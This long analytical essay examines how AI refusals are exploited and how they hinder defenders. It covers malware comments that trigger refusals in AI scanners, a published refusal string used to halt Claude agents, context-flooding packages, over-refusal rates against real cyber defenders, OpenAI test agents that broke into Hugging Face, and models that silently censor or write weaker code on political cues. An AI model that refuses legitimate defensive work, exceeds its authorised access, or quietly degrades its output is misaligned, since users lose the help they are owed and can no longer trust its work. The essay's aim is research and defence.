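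Socket listed conventional methods that still catch the malware. Some search for known fragments of malicious code, or for data so random that it has probably been encrypted or scrambled. Others analyse the code's syntax, undo its disguise, or run the program and record what it does. None of these methods interprets the comment, so text about weapons cannot stop them. Tom's Hardware reported that Hades had a separate defence against being run for analysis, which was to erase itself if it detected a sandbox, an isolated environment in which analysts run suspicious programs.

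The comment is probably most dangerous to unattended automated systems. A pipeline that only counts reported problems would record none and continue. A programmer who casually asks a chatbot about a package would see a paused chat, as the user who gave the file to Fable 5 did, and might well become suspicious. Tom's Hardware worried that such a programmer might get a reassuring answer, but a refusal would not produce one.

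### GuardBreaker

In August, ESET found a decoy request in UAC-0099's Windows script. The request, which ESET named GuardBreaker, is a short comment about making a nuclear weapon. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program used only by UAC-0099 that brings in further malware. According to Help Net Security, UAC-0099 typically attacks transport and energy organisations and has passed validated targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Missing this script could therefore have far worse consequences than a stolen password.

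ESET inferred the attackers' aim from the comment, which has no effect when the script runs. UAC-0099's other recent attacks support this inference. ESET notes that in those attacks the group checked whether the victim's computer was running IDA, which analysts use to take programs apart, or Wireshark, which they use to record network traffic. A group that checks for these tools would plausibly prepare for an AI scanner too.

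ESET also suggests that UAC-0099 was accounting for an AI system in the target's defences. This is possible, but the comment is weak evidence that the target had such a system. Adding a one-line comment takes almost no effort, so the group could have put it in every script it sent out in case a scanner stopped at it.

ESET also does not identify a scanner that stopped. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, had already described the infection chain in July, so human analysts had not missed the campaign as a whole. It is unknown whether the comment delayed anyone.

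The technique's spread is poor evidence that it works, because adding the line takes so little effort that a malware author might do it even if it helped once in a thousand scans. The line could also make the malware easier to detect. Windows scripts don't ordinarily mention building a nuclear weapon, so a simple word search could find the file until the attackers changed the wording. ESET notes that the decoy is in plain view, whereas most evasion techniques depend on concealment.

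### Anthropic's test string

The clearest demonstrations of a triggered refusal used a fixed string of characters that made Claude refuse, rather than text about weapons. Anthropic published the string in its documentation so that programmers could test whether their software handles a refusal correctly. Without it, they would have had to write a request that really broke the rules and hope the classifier caught it.

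Nick Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explained that an attacker could abuse the string simply by getting it into text that Claude would read, such as a stored document, an error log or a message in a shared chat. He blamed applications that add text from strangers to a prompt without any safeguard, and did not consider this a vulnerability in Claude itself. The string was much more dependable for an attacker than a paragraph about weapons, because the attacker did not have to guess what a classifier would flag.

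A single use of the string could disable a conversation indefinitely. A language model does not remember earlier messages, so a chat program typically resends the whole conversation with every new question. If the string was anywhere in that history, Claude refused again, whatever the new question was. Anthropic tells programmers to reset the conversation after a refusal and warns that they will otherwise get further refusals. If a programmer had overlooked this, the assistant kept refusing until somebody removed the message containing the string.

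In a shared chat, one participant could use the string to stop the assistant from responding to anyone. A customer could halt a system that sorts support tickets by putting the string in a ticket. Frichette also pointed out that users might plant it in their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check. The string helped attackers identify services running on Claude, because a service that stopped when it received the string was evidently one of them.

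Lukasz Olejnik gave the example of an automated assessment in which a model extracts evidence from a submitted design document or source code. If the submission's author has put the string in a footer, the model may stop before the checks begin. Olejnik therefore listed evasion and audit suppression alongside denial of service. As with malware, the author benefits only if the organisation accepts a submission that nobody has assessed.

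*The Refusal String Attack* reports that someone used the string against an AI agent through Wikipedia. The credited author, clawtom, is the agent itself, a program built on Claude, and there appears to be no independent confirmation. The agent ran on a schedule and regularly fetched its Wikipedia talk page, where other users can leave messages. A visitor posted the string there with a remark about testing the "claude killswitch", and every session that fetched the page after that failed.

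The cause took twelve hours to find. The sessions ended without an error message, as they might after a timeout or a bug. The logs contained usage policy violations, but these drew attention to the agent's behavior and away from what it was reading. Removing the Wikipedia task did not help, apparently because the string was still in the agent's stored history from earlier runs. The agent's operator, Bryan, finally changed the software to replace the string before Claude could read it, and cleared the history. The visitor needed no special access, since anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page.

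The blogger Aphyr, fed up with spam written by language models, added the string to every page of the blog so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read one of them. In a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paused the chat and cited its safety filters. The string worked only in certain parts of a page. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to have an effect.

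This probably would not have reduced the spam much, since spammers can use another company's model, but the string would have affected ordinary readers who wanted Claude to summarise a post. One commenter asked whether the string could also make Claude refuse to work on a code repository, and Aphyr thought it could. Another complained that publicity would lead somebody to write a tool that strips the string out. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep it secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation.

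Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026. The repair was presumably easy, because the string had no dangerous meaning and Anthropic could disable it without making Claude answer harmful questions. Defenders of refusals can fairly say that these incidents discredit a testing feature but don't weaken the case for restricting dangerous content.

Anthropic has no equally simple fix for text about weapons, because the classifiers are supposed to react to it. Anthropic's current documentation, which uses Opus 5.5 in its example, also still warns that refusals can persist if a conversation continues without a reset. An attacker who gets a real refusal into a conversation's history may therefore cause the same lasting failure in badly written software.

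### The names ChatGPT would not write

OpenAI had a similar problem in late 2024, when users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect. Some belonged to people about whom ChatGPT had made false and damaging claims, including an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue for defamation and an American law professor. Because ChatGPT stopped abruptly whatever the subject of the conversation, the cause was probably a fixed filter on its output rather than a trained refusal. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again.

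The filter was easy to exploit. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put the name in an image in faint lettering, and ChatGPT stopped when it tried to reproduce the text. A website owner could in principle have used the same names to keep ChatGPT from summarising a page. OpenAI had apparently introduced the filter to protect a few people from false statements, but it let outsiders interrupt other people's conversations. It also blocked harmless questions about other people with the same names.

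### Why critics expect more of this

In all these cases, an outsider could predict what would make the model stop. Critics think any effective restriction has this weakness, because it has to react reliably to forbidden content and customers need to know roughly what it forbids. An attacker can use the same knowledge to decide what to plant. Keeping the rules secret would not help much, since people already know that models refuse to help build nuclear weapons. According to JFrog's analysis, "the refusal is the attack" in this kind of malware, although a refusal is normally the safe outcome.

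Clive Robinson, commenting under Schneier's post, argued that attackers can already disguise a forbidden request so that a filter misses it. He saw no reason why they could not also always find text that a filter catches during analysis but that does nothing when the program runs. He expects an arms race like the early one between virus writers and antivirus companies.

Robinson's argument is informal, but it probably understates how easy it is to trigger a refusal. An attacker only has to make a forbidden request obvious, whereas getting past a filter requires hiding the request's meaning and still obtaining a usable answer. Better defenses against jailbreaks may even make triggering easier. Anthropic's newer classifiers can catch a request scattered through harmless text, so they will presumably also react to forbidden text scattered through a file.

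Attackers can also choose which restricted subject to use. ESET suggests that they could present parts of their malicious code as confidential information, which might lead a cautious model not to examine it. Each new category that a developer restricts gives attackers another kind of text to try. This matters most when the restriction is broad, because broad restrictions are easier to trigger. One sentence can trigger a filter that reacts to any mention of a weapon, but to trigger a filter that reacts only to detailed weapons instructions, an attacker has to obtain or write something close to such instructions.

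A predictable refusal probably doesn't always help an attacker. A model may recognise that a weapons request is part of the file it is examining and continue the analysis. A scanner's builder can also ensure that a refusal never counts as a pass, which would defeat the purpose of the Hades and GuardBreaker comments even if the model refused every time.

Removing refusals would not secure a weak scanner either. ESET describes a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, in which the attackers repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times ahead of the malicious code. They hoped to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, before it reached the malware. A model with no safety training would have the same problem.

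The critics' argument is strongest where the refusal itself does the damage. Holding back an unexamined file keeps malware out, but an assistant that stops working when it reads a poisoned message has already failed its users. Clawtom compares Anthropic's string to EICAR, a harmless file used to check that antivirus programs are working. But an antivirus program that finds the EICAR file raises an alarm and identifies the file, whereas the Wikipedia agent's sessions ended without any indication of which page had stopped them.

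## The case that refusals leave defenders without help

A model may refuse to help a security analyst even if nobody has planted text to cause a refusal, because ordinary malware and break-in records contain the kind of material that cyber classifiers are built to catch. Critics who work in cyber defence think such refusals can do more harm than good, because attackers have ways around them that defenders lack.

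### Unequal rules

In the asymmetry argument, a defender and an attacker want the same help from a model. The defender works openly for a known organisation, is bound by the terms of an AI provider that can close the account, and usually has to follow an employer's rules about where its data may go. The defender is also short of time during a break-in. The attacker can lie about the purpose of a request, use somebody else's account, or download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. Because the attacker chooses when to start, they can do all of this in advance.

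The effects of refusals on attackers and defenders might cancel out, but only if everyone used models with the same restrictions and nobody got around them, according to an IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University (2026) republished. In the article, Alex Levinson, who directs a student cyber-defence competition, calls the asymmetry between the two sides "the paramount problem of our time".

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders would gain more than attackers if companies lifted the restrictions. Defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can use a model to find flaws in the software before releasing it. Skilled attackers, in his view, have less to gain because they can already get into any organisation they want with traditional methods. He would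 make the strongest cyber models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

Saxe also assumes that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models whose owners watch for misuse. This is doubtful, because many attackers evidently use the same restricted models as defenders. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign had Claude do most of their work, and Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The asymmetry argument can still hold, because it requires only that refusals slow attackers less than defenders. But it then depends on how many attackers would switch models and how good the alternatives are.

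### Why defence looks like attack

A malware analyst gives a model some disguised code and asks it to undo the disguise and explain each step. A criminal who had bought the same malware and wanted to adapt it might make the same request. Attackers and defenders may also both ask for a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A careful defender runs the exploit after repairing the flaw to make sure that it now fails.

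A question about how to search a log, a computer's record of what has happened on it, is usually harmless. After a break-in, however, the log may contain the intruder's exact commands, pieces of malicious code, and the addresses of the servers that controlled that code. If an analyst submits the log, a classifier that examines the whole request will be processing a great deal of attack material and perhaps one short question.

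The cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, quoted by the policy institute CEPA, observes that exploiting and defending a network begin with the same steps. As with GTG-1002, the difference is often who is asking and with what authority, as CTech points out, and a model usually can't determine either. A longer conversation may provide more context than a single prompt, but an attacker can invent a plausible history.

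### Defensive Refusal Bias

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the AI evaluation company Scale AI measured how often models refuse people who are certainly defenders. They used 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Each exchange was one prompt and one answer. Levinson, a co-author, was Scale AI's head of security at the time.

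The researchers tested three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, such as a statement that the model could not help or a reference to its guidelines. The researchers counted flat refusals together with polite deflections and answers too vague to use. They used other word lists to sort the prompts by task and to record whether each prompt contained attack vocabulary or any mention of permission.

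| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into. It had the highest rate, which is surprising because it sounds less like an attack than taking malware apart does.

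The researchers' attack vocabulary consisted of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused prompts containing at least one of these words 2.72 times as often as other prompts (30.5% versus 11.2%), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

Models refused more often when users said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) or "authorized", compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. When the researchers had a language model remove these phrases but keep the technical request, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with jailbreaks, in which people often falsely claim to be authorised.

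In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) writes that models were somewhat more willing to answer when a defender described an active incident, but that this advantage disappeared if the prompt also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission.

The paper's most serious warning is about defensive agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of tasks on their own. When a model refuses, a student can reword the question or do the job by hand, but an agent may fail, or even report that it has finished, and leave the computer exposed. Operators often tell these agents that they have permission to analyse threats, which might itself make refusals more likely. This is a reasonable worry, but the study did not test any agents.

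### How far the study can be trusted

The study shows that these models refused real defenders fairly often. Its explanation of why is less well supported, partly because of how it counted refusals. Its program recorded a refusal whenever an answer contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A good explanation of a suspicious file might well contain either phrase, so the refusal rates for malware analysis and for prompts with attack vocabulary are the most likely to be too high.

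Three of the researchers checked the program against their own reading of 200 answers. The program flagged 50% as refusals and the researchers 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. This implies that about 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and that it missed about five refusals among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this may not be true of the overall rate. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so flagged answers were much more common in the sample. If the program was also wrong about 35% of flagged answers and 5% of unflagged answers in the full set, the number of refusals it missed would roughly equal the number it wrongly counted, and the overall rate would still be about 12%.

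Attack vocabulary also accounts for only a small share of the refusals, despite the 2.72-fold figure. Judging from the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the 11 words, and these prompts accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to predict refusals. They scored each prediction method by how often it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attack vocabulary and claims of permission together scored 0.572, while embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, scored 0.827. The models apparently refused prompts because their overall meaning was close to something harmful, and a defender can't avoid that by choosing different words.

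The 2.72-fold figure comes from sorting different prompts by the words in them, although the paper's summary describes the requests as "semantically equivalent". Students who wrote "payload" were probably asking for different things from students who did not, so some of the gap may reflect the tasks rather than the words. The paper's rewriting test removed claims of permission but deliberately kept the attack vocabulary, so it cannot show how much of the gap is due to the words.

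The result on claims of permission is better supported, because the researchers changed the prompts and tried them again, but the drop from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to only about ten refusals. Some refused prompts might have been answered on a second try without any change, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researchers do not report a test with unchanged prompts. Their highest refusal rate, 50% for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, appears to come from only about ten prompts.

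An example from Campbell and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a request is defensive. A student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, in order to train a team. Llama refused the original request but answered a rewritten version. The student's purpose was legitimate, but the program would work just as well for an attacker. Campbell and colleagues treat every prompt as legitimate because of where it came from. That is a fair description of the students, but no model could have inferred it from the text.

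The study also covers only one competition, held in April 2025, and models that are now old. Levinson told IEEE Spectrum that restrictions have tightened since then, but that he and his colleagues had not had a chance to repeat the test. Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said in the same article that Fable would not even read some academic papers for him, and that OpenAI's models were more accommodating. These remarks suggest that the problem persists, but they don't show how common it is.

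It is also unclear whether the refusals harmed the students. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but their paper does not report the result. A team that had one request in eight refused may have lost the competition because of it, or may have reworded its questions and continued.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models and datasets, had the problem that Campbell and colleagues had described. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the break-in from 9 to 13 July. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems, and they were looking for the answers. OpenAI said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*,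 2026).

Hugging Face did not yet know any of this when it began to reconstruct what the intruders had done. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, too many to go through quickly by hand, so it turned to leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Its later technical report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which, as Forlini quotes it, "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face complained in the report that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one.

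The students at the competition had met no refusals in log analysis. The results probably differ because Hugging Face submitted the attackers' own commands, while many of the students' questions were probably about how to use logging tools. Newer models with stricter safeguards may also have contributed. In either case, a low refusal rate on everyday questions about a task is poor evidence that a model will help with the same task after a real attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that companies should not assume their response tools will work on real attack material.

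Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also meant that the stolen passwords and the attack data never left the company. Hugging Face wrote that the model helped it do in hours what would usually take days.

The company then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and access keys. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. OpenAI admitted the company to a verified access programme, according to CNA.

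The damage was limited, given how much of the company's network the agents had reached. They stole credentials and opened some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to the company's summary, which Schneier (2026) relays in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

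Nobody has shown that the refusals made this damage worse. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost switching models, and it describes the refusals as an obstacle to forensic analysis, the work of finding out what an intruder has already done. A delay at that stage can still matter, because a company needs to know which passwords were stolen to decide which to change first. However, a different failure probably caused a longer delay. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's systems detected suspicious events during the attack but rated them too low in severity, so nobody connected them until afterward. The company has since changed its alerts so that they reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

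The case is also weaker evidence about attackers than about defenders. Hugging Face said its attacker "was bound by no usage policy". That was true because OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on its own models for a test, not because a criminal had picked a less restricted model to avoid refusals.

CNA quotes Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, as saying that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company's business depends heavily on open models, so he had a commercial reason to say so. Hugging Face was more restrained in its formal disclosure, where it said the experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

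### OpenCode

OpenCode makes an open-source AI coding agent of the same name. It also runs a web platform, OpenCode Console, where customers can store their API keys for commercial models. On 16 October 2026, attackers broke into an older Console system and stole keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, and Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

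OpenCode co-founder Dax Raad said the attackers kept trying to get into the company's systems for 48 hours, and that it had to keep its own AI agents running to respond. On 18 October he wrote on X that leading models had helped with the investigation at first, then started to refuse. Axios reported on the refusals two days later. According to SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, which relays the Axios report, the models' safety restrictions blocked requests once the investigation reached code that might be malicious.

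This pattern fits how classifiers work, because an investigation often begins with general questions about what went wrong, which a model can answer, and reaches the malware only later. A late refusal may be worse for defenders than an immediate one, because a team that has built its response around a model then has to find a replacement in the middle of an attack.

OpenCode obtained access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's verified access programme for defenders. Raad said this improved the team's ability to investigate, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*. OpenCode also emailed affected customers and told them to cancel and replace their keys. The three AI companies blocked exposed keys or helped sort out the charges. Raad wrote on 19 October that OpenCode clearly had to be more proactive and had made many improvements in the past few days.

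Most of the known harm probably had little to do with the refusals. The attackers had the keys before the investigation began, and at least one customer saw spending alerts from all three providers on the first night. A faster investigation might have stopped some later attempt or limited the charges, but no published account says so. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) notes that OpenCode has not explained how the attackers got in, how it stored the keys or how far the attackers misused them.

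The account of the refusals comes from Raad alone. The published reports don't name the models that refused, and give no number of blocked requests or hours lost. His account is believable because it closely resembles Hugging Face's experience, but two public accounts can't show how often this happens. A company whose model answered every question during an attack would have had no reason to mention it.

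### The safety penalty

In *The safety penalty*, David J. Bianco (2026) of Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, uses the title phrase for the friction that arises when safeguards meant to protect the public get in the way of legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the task by hand, and in a live attack the analyst can't recover that time. Bianco accepts that the safeguards make sense in an ordinary business. He objects to their effect on security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, because many of them now depend on models that other companies run and restrict.

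He argues that refusals were worth putting up with until a few months before he wrote, because the leading commercial models reasoned and programmed so much better than open-weight ones. The newest commercial models have stronger cyber abilities but also tighter restrictions, and in his judgment the open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. A defender may now put up with the refusals without getting a better model.

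Bianco proposes "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. He argues that a security team should either have another model ready for when the first one refuses, or use one that does not refuse at all. He also recommends that organisations record how often their models refuse. This is good advice regardless of the rest of his argument, because the debate lacks such records. If a team sent 200 requests during an attack and its model refused 12.2% of them, the rate at the student competition, it would lose about 24 answers. If each refusal added ten minutes of work, an analyst would lose about four hours. The real figure could be far higher if the refusals all affected one urgent task.

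Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because running open-weight models is its business. Some security companies are also well prepared. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes one, Aisle, that already combines commercial models with open ones it has trained on its own expertise. Small businesses have neither the staff nor the hardware for this, and according to the same article, at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Refusals therefore probably do the most harm to organisations that were already badly protected.

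Bianco overstates his case when he writes that the adversary faces none of this penalty. The attackers in Anthropic's reports had to disguise their purpose or split their work into small pieces, and some of them lost their accounts. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model avoids those obstacles but needs the hardware to run it, and may have to accept a weaker model. Bianco has good reason to think that a well-prepared attacker faces a smaller penalty than a defender in the middle of an emergency, but he measures neither.

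### Attackers who say they are defenders

AI companies reply that a model that helped everyone who claimed to be a defender would also help attackers. GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals by making that claim. CNA cites such deception as a reason AI companies hesitate to relax their safeguards, despite complaints from security professionals. Answering a dual-use request is risky even when the user is honest about it.

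Models were found to refuse more often when a prompt claimed permission, and this reply suggests they may have good reason to. Such a claim is evidence of innocence only if defenders make it more often than attackers do. Every student in the competition was a real defender, yet the reported percentages imply that only about one prompt in 18 claimed permission. If attackers made the claim in one prompt in five, it would multiply the odds that its sender was an attacker by between three and four, and a model would be right to become more suspicious. Nobody has measured how often attackers make such claims, but making one takes them no effort.

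Campbell and colleagues call the effect of these claims a failure to take authorisation seriously. They are right that it punishes honest people for explaining themselves, but training a model to accept their explanations would give every attacker a simple jailbreak. Their better proposal is to have the system around the model signal authorisation, rather than relying on claims in the prompt. Someone would then have to verify the defender's identity before the request arrives.

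Several critics of the present restrictions would accept such checks. Covino favours verified access programmes because the provider could trace serious abuse to the user. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, made a similar argument to CNA's readers after the Hugging Face attack, saying that AI companies should change who gets access to which abilities rather than abandon their safeguards. But a company that applies only after a break-in has already lost time. OpenAI gave Hugging Face and OpenCode special access after other models had refused them, and both were well known in the AI industry. A hospital or small town under attack at the weekend could hardly count on the same attention.

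## The case that political and undisclosed restrictions make output less safe

Critics consider hidden restrictions more dangerous than open refusals, especially when the output is code that somebody will run. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the company knew that it needed another model, whereas a user who unknowingly gets a worse answer has no reason to look for one. Critics also distrust restrictions that serve a government or the provider instead of the public.

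Restrictions on a model's output differ in their purpose and, independently, in whether users can see them. A filter on nerve-agent recipes is meant to prevent injury, a ban on criticising a ruling party serves a government, and a ban on helping competitors serves the provider. A developer can enforce any of these openly, by having the model refuse, or silently, by having it omit information or give worse answers.

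An open refusal makes an answer unavailable, while a silent change damages its integrity. A programmer who is refused code can write it by hand or try another model, but one who gets flawed code with a confident explanation may deploy it, and an attacker can find the flaw months later. Testing the model beforehand may not help if its code gets worse only when certain subjects come up and the tests never mention them.

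Careful programmers review a model's code because every model makes mistakes, and they decide how closely to review it based on how good its code usually is. If a hidden restriction makes the code worse for some users, those users will review it less closely than they should.

### Political censorship

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call refusals and canned denials "hard censorship", and the omission or playing down of key facts "soft censorship". They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found censorship in every group of models, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. Hard and soft censorship rarely occurred together, so counting only refusals will miss much of the censorship.

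DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, makes models that write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports few outright refusals but many answers that omitted material from the reasoning. The gap between reasoning and answer was largest for politically sensitive prompts, particularly those that mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to mobilise. Models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers also sometimes state falsehoods about sensitive topics, according to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026).

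*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are cautious about politics in general by sending them political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. The potential for collective action also affected refusals more than the political message did, and the models resisted even peaceful mobilisation in support of the government. Comparing countries within each model gives better evidence than the overall gap between Chinese and other models, because that gap depended on which models were included.

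Silent censorship is hard to detect even for someone who has the model's parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to find prompts that trigger hidden behaviour. The method ranks the prompts, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For censored political topics, its best scores were 0.54 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 0.22 on a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.16 for random guessing. It scored 0.94 on a model that underperformed on purpose. Customers who can only use a model over the internet cannot run this kind of test, because they cannot see the model's internal activity.

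There is good evidence that some models censor political information, often without telling users. But the security argument holds only if political restrictions also degrade work that has nothing to do with politics.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The main evidence for this comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published in November 2025 by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. It ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so that no outside filter could affect the results.

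CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. The prompt could describe the customer, for example as a financial institution, and could also mention a location or a group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of the 121 combinations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5.

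DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the increase is 43%.

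In one example, CrowdStrike asked for code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the program, handled user data insecurely and produced code that was not valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. Its output still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. The website worked, but anyone could open the administrator's panel and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every resulting website had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club had flaws too, but CrowdStrike judged them much less serious.

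DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined in one sentence. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal must come from the model's own parameters. A refusal is unfair to the customer but produces no insecure code, so the 45% refusal rate is weaker evidence of a security risk than the smaller increase in flawed code.

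CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the "core socialist values" that Chinese rules require, and that the model learned from this to associate certain groups with bad things, so it would behave badly whenever those groups came up. CrowdStrike compares this to *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere. However, the known effect runs from insecure code to other bad behaviour. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) recounts how earlier researchers trained models to write insecure code and got hostile answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation and admits that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

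Another of its results fits the political explanation poorly. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, code for a system run by Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Almost every government opposes Islamic State, so ordinary safety training might have the same side effect as political training.

### How well the result holds up

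CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in making AI-written code look risky, and it advertises its Falcon platform on the page that reports the study. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the company of picking its worst result, since it gave the 27% rate for one very specific customer but no general rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet.

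The arithmetic supports his suspicion. Each combination received 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 120 combinations compared against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and CrowdStrike mentions no correction for this. CrowdStrike also doesn't give the rate for an industrial control system outside Tibet, so the type of customer may account for some of the increase.

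The scoring is a smaller problem. A human expert checked 85 answers, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them. Random mistakes would make a real difference look smaller, but the scoring model may have marked code more harshly when it was for an industrial control system, which could create a false difference.

A group in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to reproduce the effect and failed. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four attempts:

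- The group first copied CrowdStrike's approach with two sensitive subjects and a neutral one, on 20 tasks with five runs each.
- It then replaced the 1-to-5 score with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.
- It tested whether the model became worse at programming in general.
- Finally, it ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of tests by Meta and CrowdStrike that uses a conventional program to find flaws instead of a language model.

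The group noticed no difference in any of them. In the general programming test, the model refused only after the prompt linked the customer to a Falun Gong "terrorist group".

This failure is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The first attempt had only 100 answers per subject, and even if the true rates were 19% and 27%, a test of that size would detect the difference only about one time in four. The group's scoring method counted 85% of the code as vulnerable even when the prompt had no sensitive subject, which left little room for an increase. As gersonkroiz acknowledges, the group had no security background and CrowdStrike had left out many details. The last attempt is more informative because it was larger and did not rely on a language model to judge the code.

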